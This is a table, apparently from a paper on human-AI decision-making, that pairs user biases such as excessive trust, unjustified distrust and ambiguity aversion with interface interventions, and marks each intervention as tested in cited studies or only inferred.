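| Unjustified distrust | Low trust; AI more accurate than the user | Give reasons for the answer | Tested by Srinivasan and Thomason, without checking whether the distrust was justified |
| Excessive trust | High trust; AI sometimes wrong | Give reasons against the answer, or add a short pause | Tested by Srinivasan and Thomason |
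| Failure to notice an important decision | Skilled; has time to think | Flag the decision without recommending an answer | Tested in chess by Poulidis and colleagues |
| High cost of checking | Can recognize a mistake once it is visible; hard task | Make mistakes easy to see | Tested in mazes by Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Overrated ability | Confident; less accurate than the AI | Show the user's past results beside the AI's | Inferred; a tutorial by He and colleagues had unclear effects |
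| Information bias before advice | More accurate than the AI | Say beforehand that the advice is unlikely to help | Inferred |
| Information bias after good advice | Less accurate than the AI; limited time | Say whether another opinion could change the best choice | Inferred |
| Ambiguity aversion towards the AI | Knows own accuracy; AI better but its accuracy uncertain | State the AI's accuracy on similar questions as precisely as the evidence allows | Inferred; Nguyen's trial is testing the effect on weight of advice |
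| Ambiguity aversion towards one's own judgement | More accurate than the AI but unsure of it | Show the user's own record on similar questions | Inferred |
| Ambiguity aversion towards the options | Personal choice with no correct answer | Separate uncertainty about the options from uncertainty about the AI | Inferred |
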